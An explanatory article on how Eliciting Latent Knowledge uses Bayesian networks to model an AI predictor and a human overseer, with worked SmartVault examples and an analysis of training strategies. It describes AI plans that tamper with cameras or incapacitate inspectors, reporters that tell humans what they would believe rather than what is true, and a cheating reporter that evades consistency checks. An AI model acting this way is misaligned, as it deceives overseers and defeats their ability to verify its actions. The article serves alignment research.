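# Bayesian networks as the toy world model in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

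## What a Bayesian network is and how it reasons from evidence

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train an AI model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that its human overseers cannot check, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera they are watching. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Studying such a mapping requires assumptions about both models, and real neural networks are messy, so the paper starts with a case simple enough to analyse on paper, in which the AI and the human each reason with a Bayesian network.

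### Nodes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network, or Bayes net, is a compact way to write down a probability for every possible state of some part of the world. It consists of a directed graph and a set of probability tables. Each node stands for a variable, such as the temperature of a device or whether it is raining. An arrow from one node to another makes the first a parent of the second, and no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself. Each node's table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has a single distribution, its prior.

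Multiplying the tables together gives the joint distribution, the probability of each complete assignment of values to the variables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

A missing arrow also encodes a claim about the world. Pearl and Russell's *Bayesian Networks* gives an example with five variables. The season influences both rain and a garden sprinkler, rain and the sprinkler influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness because the season affects slipperiness only through wetness. Anyone who already knows that the pavement is wet therefore learns nothing more about slipperiness from the season. In general, a node is independent, given its parents, of every other node that is not its descendant. This rule is equivalent to the product formula.

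The independence assumptions can greatly reduce how many numbers it takes to specify a joint distribution. A joint distribution over 30 true-or-false variables has 2³⁰ entries, which must sum to one, so specifying it directly takes 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, a little over a billion. If no node has more than three parents, each node needs at most eight numbers (the probability of "true" for each combination of three parents' values), and the whole network needs at most 240. If every variable depends directly on every other, there is no reduction, because the network's tables together need as many numbers as the joint distribution.

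### A diamond, a camera and a video

A three-node network with invented numbers can show how inference works. Let R mean that a diamond is in a guarded room, with probability 95%, and let T mean that someone has tampered with the camera, with probability 1%. R and T are independent, so no arrow joins them. Let V mean that the video shows a diamond. V has both R and T as parents. In this example, tampering always means faking a diamond, so V is true exactly when R or T is true, and its probability table contains only ones and zeros.

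The product formula gives the four possible states:

| Diamond in room (R) | Camera tampered with (T) | Video shows diamond (V) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 |
| no | no | no | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 |

The first three rows add up to P(V) = 95.05%. Now suppose that a guard sees only the video, and it shows a diamond. R and T are then latent variables: they belong to the model, but the guard does not observe them directly. Inference means computing their probabilities from what the guard did observe. The observation rules out the last row, and dividing the other three by 0.9505 makes them sum to one again:

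P(R | V) = 0.95 / 0.9505 = 99.95%

P(T | V) = 0.01 / 0.9505 = 1.05%

Both probabilities rise because either cause could have produced the picture, but they rise very little because the guard already expected to see a diamond on the screen. The chance that the diamond is gone despite the video is about one in 1,900, and all of it comes from the row where the camera shows a false picture.

Then the guard walks in and finds the pedestal empty. Only the third row is left, and the probability of tampering rises from 1.05% to 100%. If the guard had found the empty pedestal before seeing any video, the probability of T would have stayed at 1%, because R and T are independent. Observing the video, their common effect, makes them dependent. If the guard instead finds the diamond in place, its presence explains the video, and the probability of T falls back to 1%. This second pattern gave the phenomenon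 its name, "explaining away", though people use the term for both. Pearl and Russell note that rule-based systems have trouble reproducing it. A rule such as "if the video shows a diamond, raise the probability of tampering" applies regardless of what else might explain the video.

### Pearl's message-passing algorithm

Listing every row is practical for three variables but not for thirty. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the method that made larger networks usable. The geneticist Sewall Wright had used similar graphs earlier, but Bayesian networks grew out of attempts in the late 1970s to model how readers combine perception with meaning. A smudged letter limits what the word can be, and the meaning of the sentence limits what the letter can be. A model of reading therefore needs evidence to travel both ways, up from the marks on the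 page and down from the meaning. This requirement shaped Pearl's method. He published a first algorithm in 1982 and a second paper, with Jin Kim, in 1983.

In this algorithm, each node exchanges short lists of numbers with its neighbours. A parent sends its child the probability of each of the parent's values, given the evidence on the parent's side of the arrow. A child sends its parent the probability of the evidence on the child's side, given each of the parent's values. A node finds its own probabilities by multiplying what it receives from its parents by what it receives from its children, then rescaling the result to sum to one.

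In the diamond network, with V observed to be true, the message from V to T consists of two numbers. The first is 1, because the video is certain to show a diamond if the camera has been tampered with. The second is 0.95, because an untampered camera shows a diamond only when there is one, and R's message to V gives that probability as 0.95. Multiplying by T's prior gives 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. Dividing 0.01 by the sum gives a 1.05% probability of tampering, as before. When the guard finds the pedestal empty, R's message changes from 0.95 to 0, V's message to T becomes 1 and 0, and the probability of tampering rises to 100%. None of these steps requires the four-row table.

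The answer is exact whenever the graph has no loops, where a loop is any closed path along the arrows, ignoring their direction. Removing any arrow from such a graph splits it into two separate pieces. Evidence in one piece can affect beliefs about the other only through that arrow, so one message can summarise all the evidence in a piece, and no evidence is counted twice.

The guarantee no longer holds if we add a fourth node, B, for whether a burglar has got in, with arrows to both R and T, because B, R, V and T then form a loop. The message from V to T is still computed as if the diamond's presence were unrelated to tampering, but tampering makes a burglar more likely and the diamond's presence less likely. One remedy is to run the algorithm twice, once assuming there is a burglar and once assuming there is none, and average the two answers, weighting each case by its probability given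 the evidence. Suermondt and Cooper analysed this method in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*. A loop cutset is a set of nodes which, once fixed, leaves the rest of the network free of loops. B works as a cutset here but V does not, because fixing a common effect makes its causes dependent on each other. Each additional true-or-false node in the cutset doubles the number of runs.

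By 1988, the theory was developed enough for a textbook, Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. The book moves from message passing in chains and trees to graphs without loops in which a node may have several parents. A section then covers three ways to handle loops: grouping nodes into clusters, the case-by-case method just described, and random simulation. The book's intended uses ranged from medical diagnosis to speech recognition. Bayesian networks later replaced the ad hoc rules that expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, had used to handle uncertainty.

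### Why exact inference is hard in general

No known method of exact inference is fast on every network with loops. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No one has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

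A fast method for exact inference would also give a fast way to solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a hard problem in NP. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In the diamond network, node V computes the formula "R or T", and a larger network can compute any formula in a similar way. Each variable is a parentless node that is true with probability one half, each clause is a node that is true exactly when the clause holds, and further nodes join the clause nodes with "and". The last node has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, so computing that probability solves the problem.

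This applies to the worst case. Many networks are easy, as *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out, and treewidth largely predicts which ones. Treewidth measures roughly how far a graph is from being a tree. Computing it involves joining all parents that share a child, dropping the arrowheads, and arranging the variables in overlapping groups that themselves form a tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that keeps that group as small as possible. The standard exact method keeps a table for each group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes but exponentially with the treewidth. For true-or-false variables, a treewidth of 2 means tables of eight entries, and a treewidth of 30 means tables of about two billion.

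Small treewidth is thus enough to make inference fast. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), argued that it is also necessary, meaning that no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can run in polynomial time when the treewidth is unbounded. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis with a new algorithm in October 2026, so the necessity result has lost its support. Cooper's NP-hardness result still stands because it never relied on the hypothesis. The necessity claim may still be true, since the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false, as Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*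 (2026). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many bounds of this type, in slightly weaker form, from an older hypothesis that the new algorithm does not affect. The refutation also does not speed anything up in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

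Christiano and colleagues explain that drawing a random world from a Bayesian network is easy, since one can pick values for the nodes without parents, then for their children, and so on. Reasoning back from an observation is hard because it means finding what best explains the observation. Drawing worlds at random and keeping only those that agree with the evidence is inefficient. If the evidence is a dark screen where the diamond should be, 19 draws in 20 are discarded even in the three-node example, and if it is a whole video, practically all of them are. Large networks therefore need better approximations, either simulations whose estimates improve as they run or methods that put bounds on the true probability.

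### Observing a variable and setting it

So far the arrows have only had to encode the right independences, and they have not needed a causal meaning. A network read this way supports only what *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) calls associational probabilities, meaning how likely one thing is given that someone has observed another. Pearl and Russell illustrate the limits of this reading with the networks Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire. Each can represent any joint distribution over fire and smoke, and when they represent the same distribution, they give the same probabilities for any evidence. But only the first correctly predicts what happens if someone switches on a smoke machine.

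A causal network is a Bayesian network in which each node's parents are its direct causes. To compute the effect of setting a variable, we delete the arrows into it, fix its value and leave every other table unchanged. Suppose an editor pastes a diamond into the video file. This sets V to true, so the arrows from R and T no longer apply. The probability that the diamond is in the room stays at 95%, whereas observing a diamond in an unedited video would have raised it to 99.95%.

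Observing a node and setting it give the same probabilities when the node has no parents, because there are no arrows into it to delete. Whether the guard discovers that the camera has been tampered with or tampers with it himself, the video is certain to show a diamond and the chance that one is really there remains 95%. This holds only if the arrows are causal. In the network Smoke → Fire, Smoke has no parents, but producing smoke with a machine does not make a fire more likely, whereas seeing smoke does. An action that a planner is free to choose can be treated as a parentless node in a causal network, provided that nothing left out of the network influences both the choice and its results. Christiano and colleagues place the action at the top of the AI's network and have the AI predict by conditioning on it, which correctly gives the action's effects when these conditions hold.

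## How the report pictures the AI and the human as two Bayesian networks

### The SmartVault

The diamond and the camera come from a thought experiment by Christiano and colleagues. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that can stop even sophisticated thieves when combined in the right way. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so the AI chooses the actions.

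The central part of the AI is a predictor, a model that uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the sequence whose predicted video rates best. Because people only have to judge the result, the owner can use plans far too complicated for anyone to follow.

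But the humans judge the result by the camera image. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera replay an old image, can get as high a rating as a plan that stops the thief. More cameras would make this harder, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But they do not want to rely on cameras, because a capable enough AI might find plans that fool every sensor at once. They also consider human inspectors to be sensors, and the AI could incapacitate the inspectors and write their report.

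*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* instead proposes getting the information from the predictor, which has to account for tampering somehow to forecast what a compromised camera will show. A second output, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how it works.

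### The predictor's network

How a good reporter would use the predictor's internal state depends on what that state is. In the test case Christiano and colleagues analyse, that state is a Bayesian network. They assume readers know the formalism and never name Pearl in the text or the 114 footnotes.

Besides the action sequence at the top, the network has two nodes at the bottom, for the footage before the action and the footage after it. The nodes in between can be anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor makes a forecast in three steps:

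1. It fixes the action and the earlier footage at their actual values.
2. It infers the joint probability distribution of all the other nodes, given those two.
3. It outputs the part of that distribution that concerns the later footage.

A real system could only approximate the second step. It also could not write out the full forecast, since there might be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible videos.

The inference produces a joint distribution that covers much more than the forecast. If the predictor expects a diamond on the screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in that distribution. In this picture, the "latent knowledge" in the paper's title is the inferred distribution over the nodes that no camera shows.

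### The human's network and the training labels

The people who label the training data also reason with a Bayesian network, but its nodes are different from the AI's. A labeller sees only the earlier footage, the action sequence and the later footage, and infers the values of the other nodes from these. To answer a question, the labeller checks the relevant nodes. For "Is the diamond still in the room?", these might be a node for the diamond's location and a node for whether the camera is working.

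This limits which questions can serve for training. If the vault carries out a plan that nobody understands, the labels will often be wrong. The simplest training method therefore uses only easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, people can follow everything it does, and any attempt to tamper is obvious. The hope is that a reporter trained to answer correctly in these cases will still do so when a much stronger AI operates the vault.

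### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to be a direct translator. It converts the predictor's inferred nodes into values for the human's nodes and then answers from the nodes the human would have used.

In the report's example, the predictor's network has a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is what is there. The human's network has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". To translate, the reporter searches the positions for the diamond, then sets the human's node to the option that covers those coordinates. Since the predictor is usually uncertain, the reporter does this for each possible arrangement of objects and adds up the probabilities of the arrangements that give the same option. If the arrangements with the diamond inside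 the vault's walls have a total probability of 2%, the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" is 2%.

Even this translation takes some work. A robber's pack has no fixed coordinates, so the reporter must first use the contents of other positions to locate the robber and the pack. If the predictor's nodes represented atoms instead of objects, the reporter would also have to recognise a diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms.

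Christiano and colleagues fear a reporter called the human simulator. It works out what a human would infer from the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted later footage, and gives that as its answer, ignoring everything else the predictor has inferred. They describe it as filling in the human's nodes with what the human would believe, whereas the direct translator fills them in with what the human should believe.

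The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training data, because people can tell what happened in every case. They therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so training on these labels doesn't favour either one. Mistakes in the labels would favour the human simulator, which reproduces them, while the direct translator would be penalised for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside. They expect that enough care could make them very rare, and they think the choice between the two reporters would be hard even with perfect labels.

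### An action that only the predictor understands

The three-node diamond network, with a node A added for the action, shows how much the two reporters can differ. A has arrows to R (the diamond is in the room) and T (someone or something has tampered with the camera). As before, V (the video shows a diamond) is true exactly when R or T is true. For ordinary actions, both the predictor's network and the human's give R a probability of 95% and T a probability of 1%.

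Now suppose one action repeatedly reads the same location in the vault's memory. This looks harmless, but it corrupts neighbouring memory cells, which freezes the camera's picture and unlocks the door. (Christiano and colleagues use a similar fault in one of their examples.) Given this action, the probability of R is 2% and that of T is 99% in the predictor's network, and the two are still independent. The human has never heard of the fault, so in the human's network R stays at 95% and T at 1%.

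The predictor now assigns a probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.01 = 99.02% to the screen showing a diamond. If the screen shows one, the direct translator gives a probability of 0.02 / 0.9902, or about 2%, that the diamond is really there. The human simulator uses the human's figures, so it gives 99.95%, the same answer as the guard in the original example.

| | Ordinary action | Memory-corrupting action |
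|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the video shows a diamond | 95.05% | 99.02% |
| Direct translator's probability for R, given a video with a diamond | 99.95% | 2.02% |
| Human simulator's probability for R, given a video with a diamond | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Direct translator's average over possible videos | 95% | 2% |
| Human simulator's average over possible videos | 95% | 98.97% |

If the video shows an empty pedestal, both reporters answer 0% whatever the action was. For ordinary actions they therefore agree on every possible video, so we can't tell them apart with any number of ordinary examples. Adding examples of tampering that people understand doesn't help either, because for those examples the human's network has the same probabilities as the predictor's, and both reporters answer 2.02%.

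The search picks the plan with the highest average score. With the direct translator, the memory-corrupting action scores 2%, which is lower than the ordinary action. With the human simulator, it scores 98.97% against the ordinary action's 95%, so the search picks the plan that loses the diamond.

The human simulator is not always this confident. Christiano and colleagues give figures for a case in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The human thinks the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of faking the picture. The predictor detects a harmless-looking feature of the actions that raises the chance of faking to 49%, so it predicts a 50% chance of seeing a diamond. A human who saw one would think faking and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator puts the probability of tampering at 25% (half of 50%). The direct translator puts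 it at 49%. The error is smaller here because the human had no strong reason to expect a real diamond. In the three-node network, the human starts out thinking a diamond in the room is 95 times as likely as tampering, and the fake picture only strengthens that belief.

### Whether a correct translation must exist

In the three-node example, both networks contain the same variable R, so there is nothing to translate. In general, the direct translator needs functions that turn the predictor's nodes into the human's. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they cannot specify precisely what these functions should do or why we should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that both networks predict well, presumably because the nodes of each correspond to something real, so one could translate from the predictor's nodes to reality and from reality to the human's nodes. ARC's *Prizes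 for ELK proposals* (2022) also assumes that a mapping exists and acknowledges that ARC does not know how to carry it out.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge looks for cases where a training method fails, so it needs only one example with an obvious translation, and it constructs one in the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and the number of live neighbours a cell has decides whether it is alive at the next step. The predictor keeps track of every cell. The human sees only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explains the counts by objects, such as a "D" of size five that moves diagonally. Each of these objects is a precise pattern of cells. To find the probability that a D is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories of the grid in which the pattern for D appears there. The human simulator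 instead reduces each history to its counts and infers the objects from them, as the human would. The paper writes out both as short programs, so a correct translation clearly exists in this world.

Other cases are less clear. Suppose the humans believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and the predictor's network has nodes for viruses but none for miasma. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would accept "miasma was present" as an answer, because something real does produce the pattern the humans attribute to miasma. They would not accept it if someone had poisoned the guests. But they regard questions like this as a matter for philosophy, and limit their problem to questions whose meaning is clear, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

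Even when a question is clear, the predictor may not contain the answer. John Wentworth, a researcher who studies how different minds come to share concepts, raised this possibility in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* (2022). A predictor only has to forecast the video, and an efficient one might never infer what happens off-screen. With the memory-corrupting action, for example, once T is true, the video shows a diamond whether or not R is true. The predictor can therefore skip R for exactly the actions where people most need to know it. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the predictor infers every node.

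The problem may be less serious than it looks, because the predictor cannot skip T. A reporter could still report whether the video shows what is really happening, and Christiano and colleagues think that would be enough for people to reject the plan. Wentworth also suggests a way to recover R. If the predictor's model includes general rules for how objects move, one could apply them to find out where the diamond went, even if the predictor never does so itself.

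### Natural latents

Two models can assign the same probabilities to everything observable and still have internal variables so different that no faithful mapping can translate between them, as Wentworth explains in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024). In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when such a mapping must exist. Their setting is close to the two-network picture, and they use Pearl's graphs as notation.

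Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. In the vault example, Alice is the human and Bob is the predictor. Alice's model has a latent variable L, and Bob's has a latent variable K. Alice wants to be sure that L is a function of K, whatever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two models agree on the probability of every combination of values of X₁ and X₂ (agreement on observables). They also assume that in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent (mediation), so the latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common.

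Their theorem adds a third condition, redundancy, which requires that each observation alone determine Alice's latent:

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated portions are independent. The theorem states that, under the two assumptions, L is a natural latent if and only if L is a function of K for every K that Bob could use.

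A natural latent is enough because every value of K must determine L. Suppose some value of K left open whether L was "hot" or "cold". X₁ and X₂ are independent given that value, so X₁ could indicate "hot" while X₂ indicated "cold". But this is impossible, because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always match in Alice's model, and Bob's model agrees with hers on the observables. For the other direction, X₁ itself satisfies mediation, since conditioning on X₁ fixes its value and so makes it independent of X₂. Bob could therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and only a redundant L is a function of both.

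Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem still holds approximately when the errors in mediation and redundancy are small. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. The majority result of one batch nearly always matches that of the other. Someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin. The coin's bias mediates between the batches, so knowing it leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

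In the vault, X₁ and X₂ could be the views from two cameras. While both cameras work, either view reveals whether the diamond is there. If nothing else links the two views, the diamond's presence is a natural latent. Then any predictor that expects the same views as the human, and has a latent that accounts for what the two views share, must encode whether the diamond is there.

Tampering that people cannot detect breaks these conditions. Given the memory-corrupting action, the predictor expects a diamond on the screen with probability 99.02%, while the human expects one with probability 95.05%. In the robber example, the figures are 50% and about 2%. Wentworth and Lorell state their theorem for exact agreement on the observables. Redundancy is an even bigger obstacle. A natural latent is a function of what each camera shows, so if both cameras show the same convincing fake, it has the same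 value as it would for a real diamond. A further observation, such as a guard's visit to the room, could distinguish the two cases. But ARC's list of the features that make the problem hardest includes tampering that no further action would reveal.

Wentworth's 2022 proposal avoids the disagreement by using only the predictor's own probabilities. If the real diamond has a tiny flaw, seeing the flaw in one frame is evidence that it will appear in others. If, under the predictor's probabilities, a flaw in the early frames would be no evidence about the late ones, then the "diamond" in the late frames is a different object, perhaps an image on a screen. A perfect copy would defeat this test, but a fake can convince people without being perfect. The greater difficulty is that the method in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* produces a single summary that mixes together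 the diamond, the walls and the lighting, and Wentworth had not yet worked out how to separate them.

The theorem does not require agreement about everything, so one could also apply it only where the human and the predictor agree. For ordinary actions and working cameras, it guarantees that some function takes the predictor's latents to the diamond's presence. But it determines that function only for the latent values that occur in those situations. The direct translator and the human simulator both compute such a function, and they differ only when the memory-corrupting action gives the latents values that were never in the training data. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the function. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents who share natural latents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and a reporter has to learn this correspondence from its labels.

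## How the picture is used to test ways of training an honest reporter

### The builder and the breaker

Training a reporter only on easy questions can produce the human simulator, because on those questions it has the same loss as the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues treat this as the first round of a game on paper between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which that method might fail, including how the predictor and the human reason there. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can object that the breaker's world contradicts itself, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

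The breaker's world only has to be possible, not likely. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they worry that a method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little time to find another. But the predictor must understand the question, the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong, and the predictor must already have the information that shows it is wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond's atoms one by one over many years would be too borderline to count.

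Two Bayesian networks suit this game because the breaker can separately vary each network's nodes, its size, the difficulty of inference in it, and the order in which the predictor computes its values. Each failure below depends on one of these features.

### Better labels

Someone who plans a break-in knows more about it than someone watching the video, so the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the result. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 90 and 17 and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the observer repeats this mistake, which the direct translator avoids.

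But the operator and the observer have the same network, and an observer who searched it for longer would also find flaw 9. The breaker's new reporter does the best inference it can in the human's network, checking all hundred flaws. It misses the operator's tampering only when the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the training data again doesn't distinguish the two reporters. They still differ on the memory-corrupting action, because the human's table gives that action a 1% chance of tampering, and more careful inference doesn't change the table.

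The builder's next step is to improve the human's network, using AI assistants that help people learn new facts about the world. Christiano and colleagues assume that these assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. The predictor's network comes from gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss, while the human's network grows through changes that people understand. These two processes may need different amounts of computation to reach the same knowledge. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can explain why a protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the AI without safeguards, so that developers have no strong reason to skip it. Within that limit, the improved human network may still lack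 facts that the predictor uses.

Imitative generalization, a speculative method, would close this gap by searching directly for the change to the human's network that lets people predict best. The search might keep the "diamond" node and add some facts about transistors. But the search selects only for good predictions, and the network that predicts best might have no "diamond" node. People could then use it to forecast videos but not to label anything else.

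The builder now has a network that predicts very well but doesn't know which parts of it correspond to diamonds or robbers. Christiano and colleagues call the search for that correspondence ontology identification. They compare it to receiving the source code of the simulation we live in. The right match between the code and everyday objects might be obvious once someone found it, but they want a procedure for recognising it in any network.

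### Penalties and the Game of Life

A regularizer might separate the two reporters if labels can't. Training would then minimise the loss on the questions plus a penalty, so it would favour the reporter with the smaller penalty when both had equal loss.

Penalising complexity is a natural way to favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, while the translator only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's network. But those definitions can get longer as the predictor's network grows, while the human's model stays the same size. If the predictor models the world in terms of atoms or fields, even the number of people in a room could need a very long definition.

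In the Game of Life example, the human's model is a short table of objects. The "D", for instance, takes one line, which lists its size, direction and speed, and how often an active region emits one (on 2% of steps). The direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each object. Writing out the pattern of a 100 by 100 object can take 10,000 bits, one per cell, while the size in the human's table only gets a few digits longer. In general, the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells, and the human's grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the human simulator is therefore simpler, and the penalty selects it. Christiano and colleagues assume these growth rates without proving them. A very regular pattern would have a much shorter description than a list of its cells, so the breaker needs objects that are irregular as well as large.

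Computation time looks more promising. The human simulator must do inference in the human's network to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's inference. But the translator also has to read the result, and in a network with 10¹³ nodes that alone could take a long time. If inference in the human's network is fast enough, the time it takes stays the same as the predictor grows, so the human simulator eventually becomes faster.

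Exact inference is hard in general, but only the training questions matter here, and they may be easy. Adding hard questions helps only if the direct translator can answer them with little computation. Questions about the contents of an encrypted message, for example, would be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much less conclusive than the earlier ones, because a clever choice of questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

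The builder can also tell the reporters apart by how much of the predictor's computation they need. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can stop earlier. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but the human simulator can't do so until the predictor has computed whether the rip appears on camera. The builder therefore penalises a reporter for all the computation used to produce the values it reads, as well as for its own.

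This fails when the predictor can infer what the human will believe before it can infer what is true. Suppose a robber rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can infer that the human will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond is safe or the human will think so. Training can select this shortcut if it ever helps.

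Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on the details of one network. It might detect a diamond by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 are equal, which would be meaningless in another network. The human simulator needs only the video nodes, so it works with almost any predictor. But a bad reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor, checking a few of the network's nodes against it, and giving nonsense answers if they don't match. Storing the description takes little space if the predictor is simple. The Game of Life, for example, has a simple description but can produce a huge network, because a few rules govern any number of cells. A realistic predictor would also need a complicated description of how the world starts out, including the people in it, so Christiano and colleagues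 do not regard this case as completely settled.

### A test based on correlations

A reporter's answers may each look reasonable but still form a strange pattern across many inputs. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with their robber example, in which a harmless-looking feature of the actions, X, raises the predictor's probability of tampering to 49%, while the human's stays at 1%. Both assign a 1% probability to a successful defence. The diamond looks safe after either tampering or a successful defence.

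The direct translator reports the predictor's figures and treats the two events as independent, so it gives both together a probability of 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49%. The human simulator puts each event at about 25%, as before, and its figure for both together is an average over the possible videos. The human expects a safe-looking diamond with probability 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% and, on seeing one, gives both events together a probability of 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.5%. The predictor gives such a video a probability of only about one half, and neither event has happened in the remaining cases, so the average is about 0.25%.

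| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | about 25% |
| Successful defence | 1% | about 25% |
| Both | 0.49% | about 0.25% |
| Both, if the events were independent | 0.49% | about 6% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the human simulator's probability of both events, but that is the figure for videos in which the diamond looks safe. They halve the other two figures, as a footnote explains, and should have halved this one to 0.25%. The correction slightly strengthens their point, since 0.25% is further from 6%.

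The negative correlation comes from explaining away, since either event alone accounts for the safe-looking diamond. In the human's own network, the videos where neither happened balance this out, and the two events are independent overall. The human simulator loses the balance because it takes the frequency of safe-looking videos from the predictor. Let t and d be the human's probabilities for tampering and defence, and let r be the predictor's probability of a safe-looking diamond divided by the human's. The human simulator then reports rt for tampering, rd for defence and rtd for both, so

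P(both) − P(tampering) × P(defence) = rtd(1 − r)

The difference is negative when the human underestimates how often the diamond will look safe (r > 1) and positive when the human overestimates it. In the example, r is about 25 and the difference is about −0.06. According to another footnote, the trainer must therefore work out the direction of the human's error before deciding which correlation to penalise. The trainer can work this out from the reporter's answers about X, tampering, defence and appearance, collected over many inputs.

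The two events might also really be correlated, for example if the vault has resources for only one of them. Christiano and colleagues claim that the human simulator's correlation will still always be more negative than the true one when r > 1. This is slightly too strong. If the predictor gave tampering and defence 25% each and ruled out both happening together, the true correlation coefficient would be −0.33 and the human simulator's would be −0.32. In their own example the gap remains wide, with a true correlation of about −0.10 and a human simulator's correlation of about −0.32.

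A bad reporter could still pass the test. It would start from the human simulator's answers, search for sets of events with a suspicious correlation, and adjust the answers to push each correlation the other way without changing the predicted video. Choosing the direction requires information about where the human's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor on many inputs to find these errors would be slow, but a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal the same ones. If the predictor's network is 10¹² times the size of the human's, using the smaller model many times still takes less computation than translating. The cheating reporter could even look more consistent than the direct translator, because it can overcorrect.

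Christiano and colleagues call their general case against consistency checks "very far from watertight". They have not fully specified the cheating method or shown that it always exists, and they think some check might make honesty require much less computation than cheating. A cheating reporter has no information about which other inputs the trainer will compare with the current one, so its answers would have to be consistent across an enormous number of possible comparisons. Similarly, in complexity theory, a weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two provers who cannot communicate than by questioning one.

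Researchers at the Alignment Research Center were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's network contains the relationships that people expect, whereas the human simulator searches for a consistent story. In a later post on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano described the Center's approach as a search for the "reason" for particular correlations in a model's output, and worked through the simple example of finding gliders in the Game of Life.

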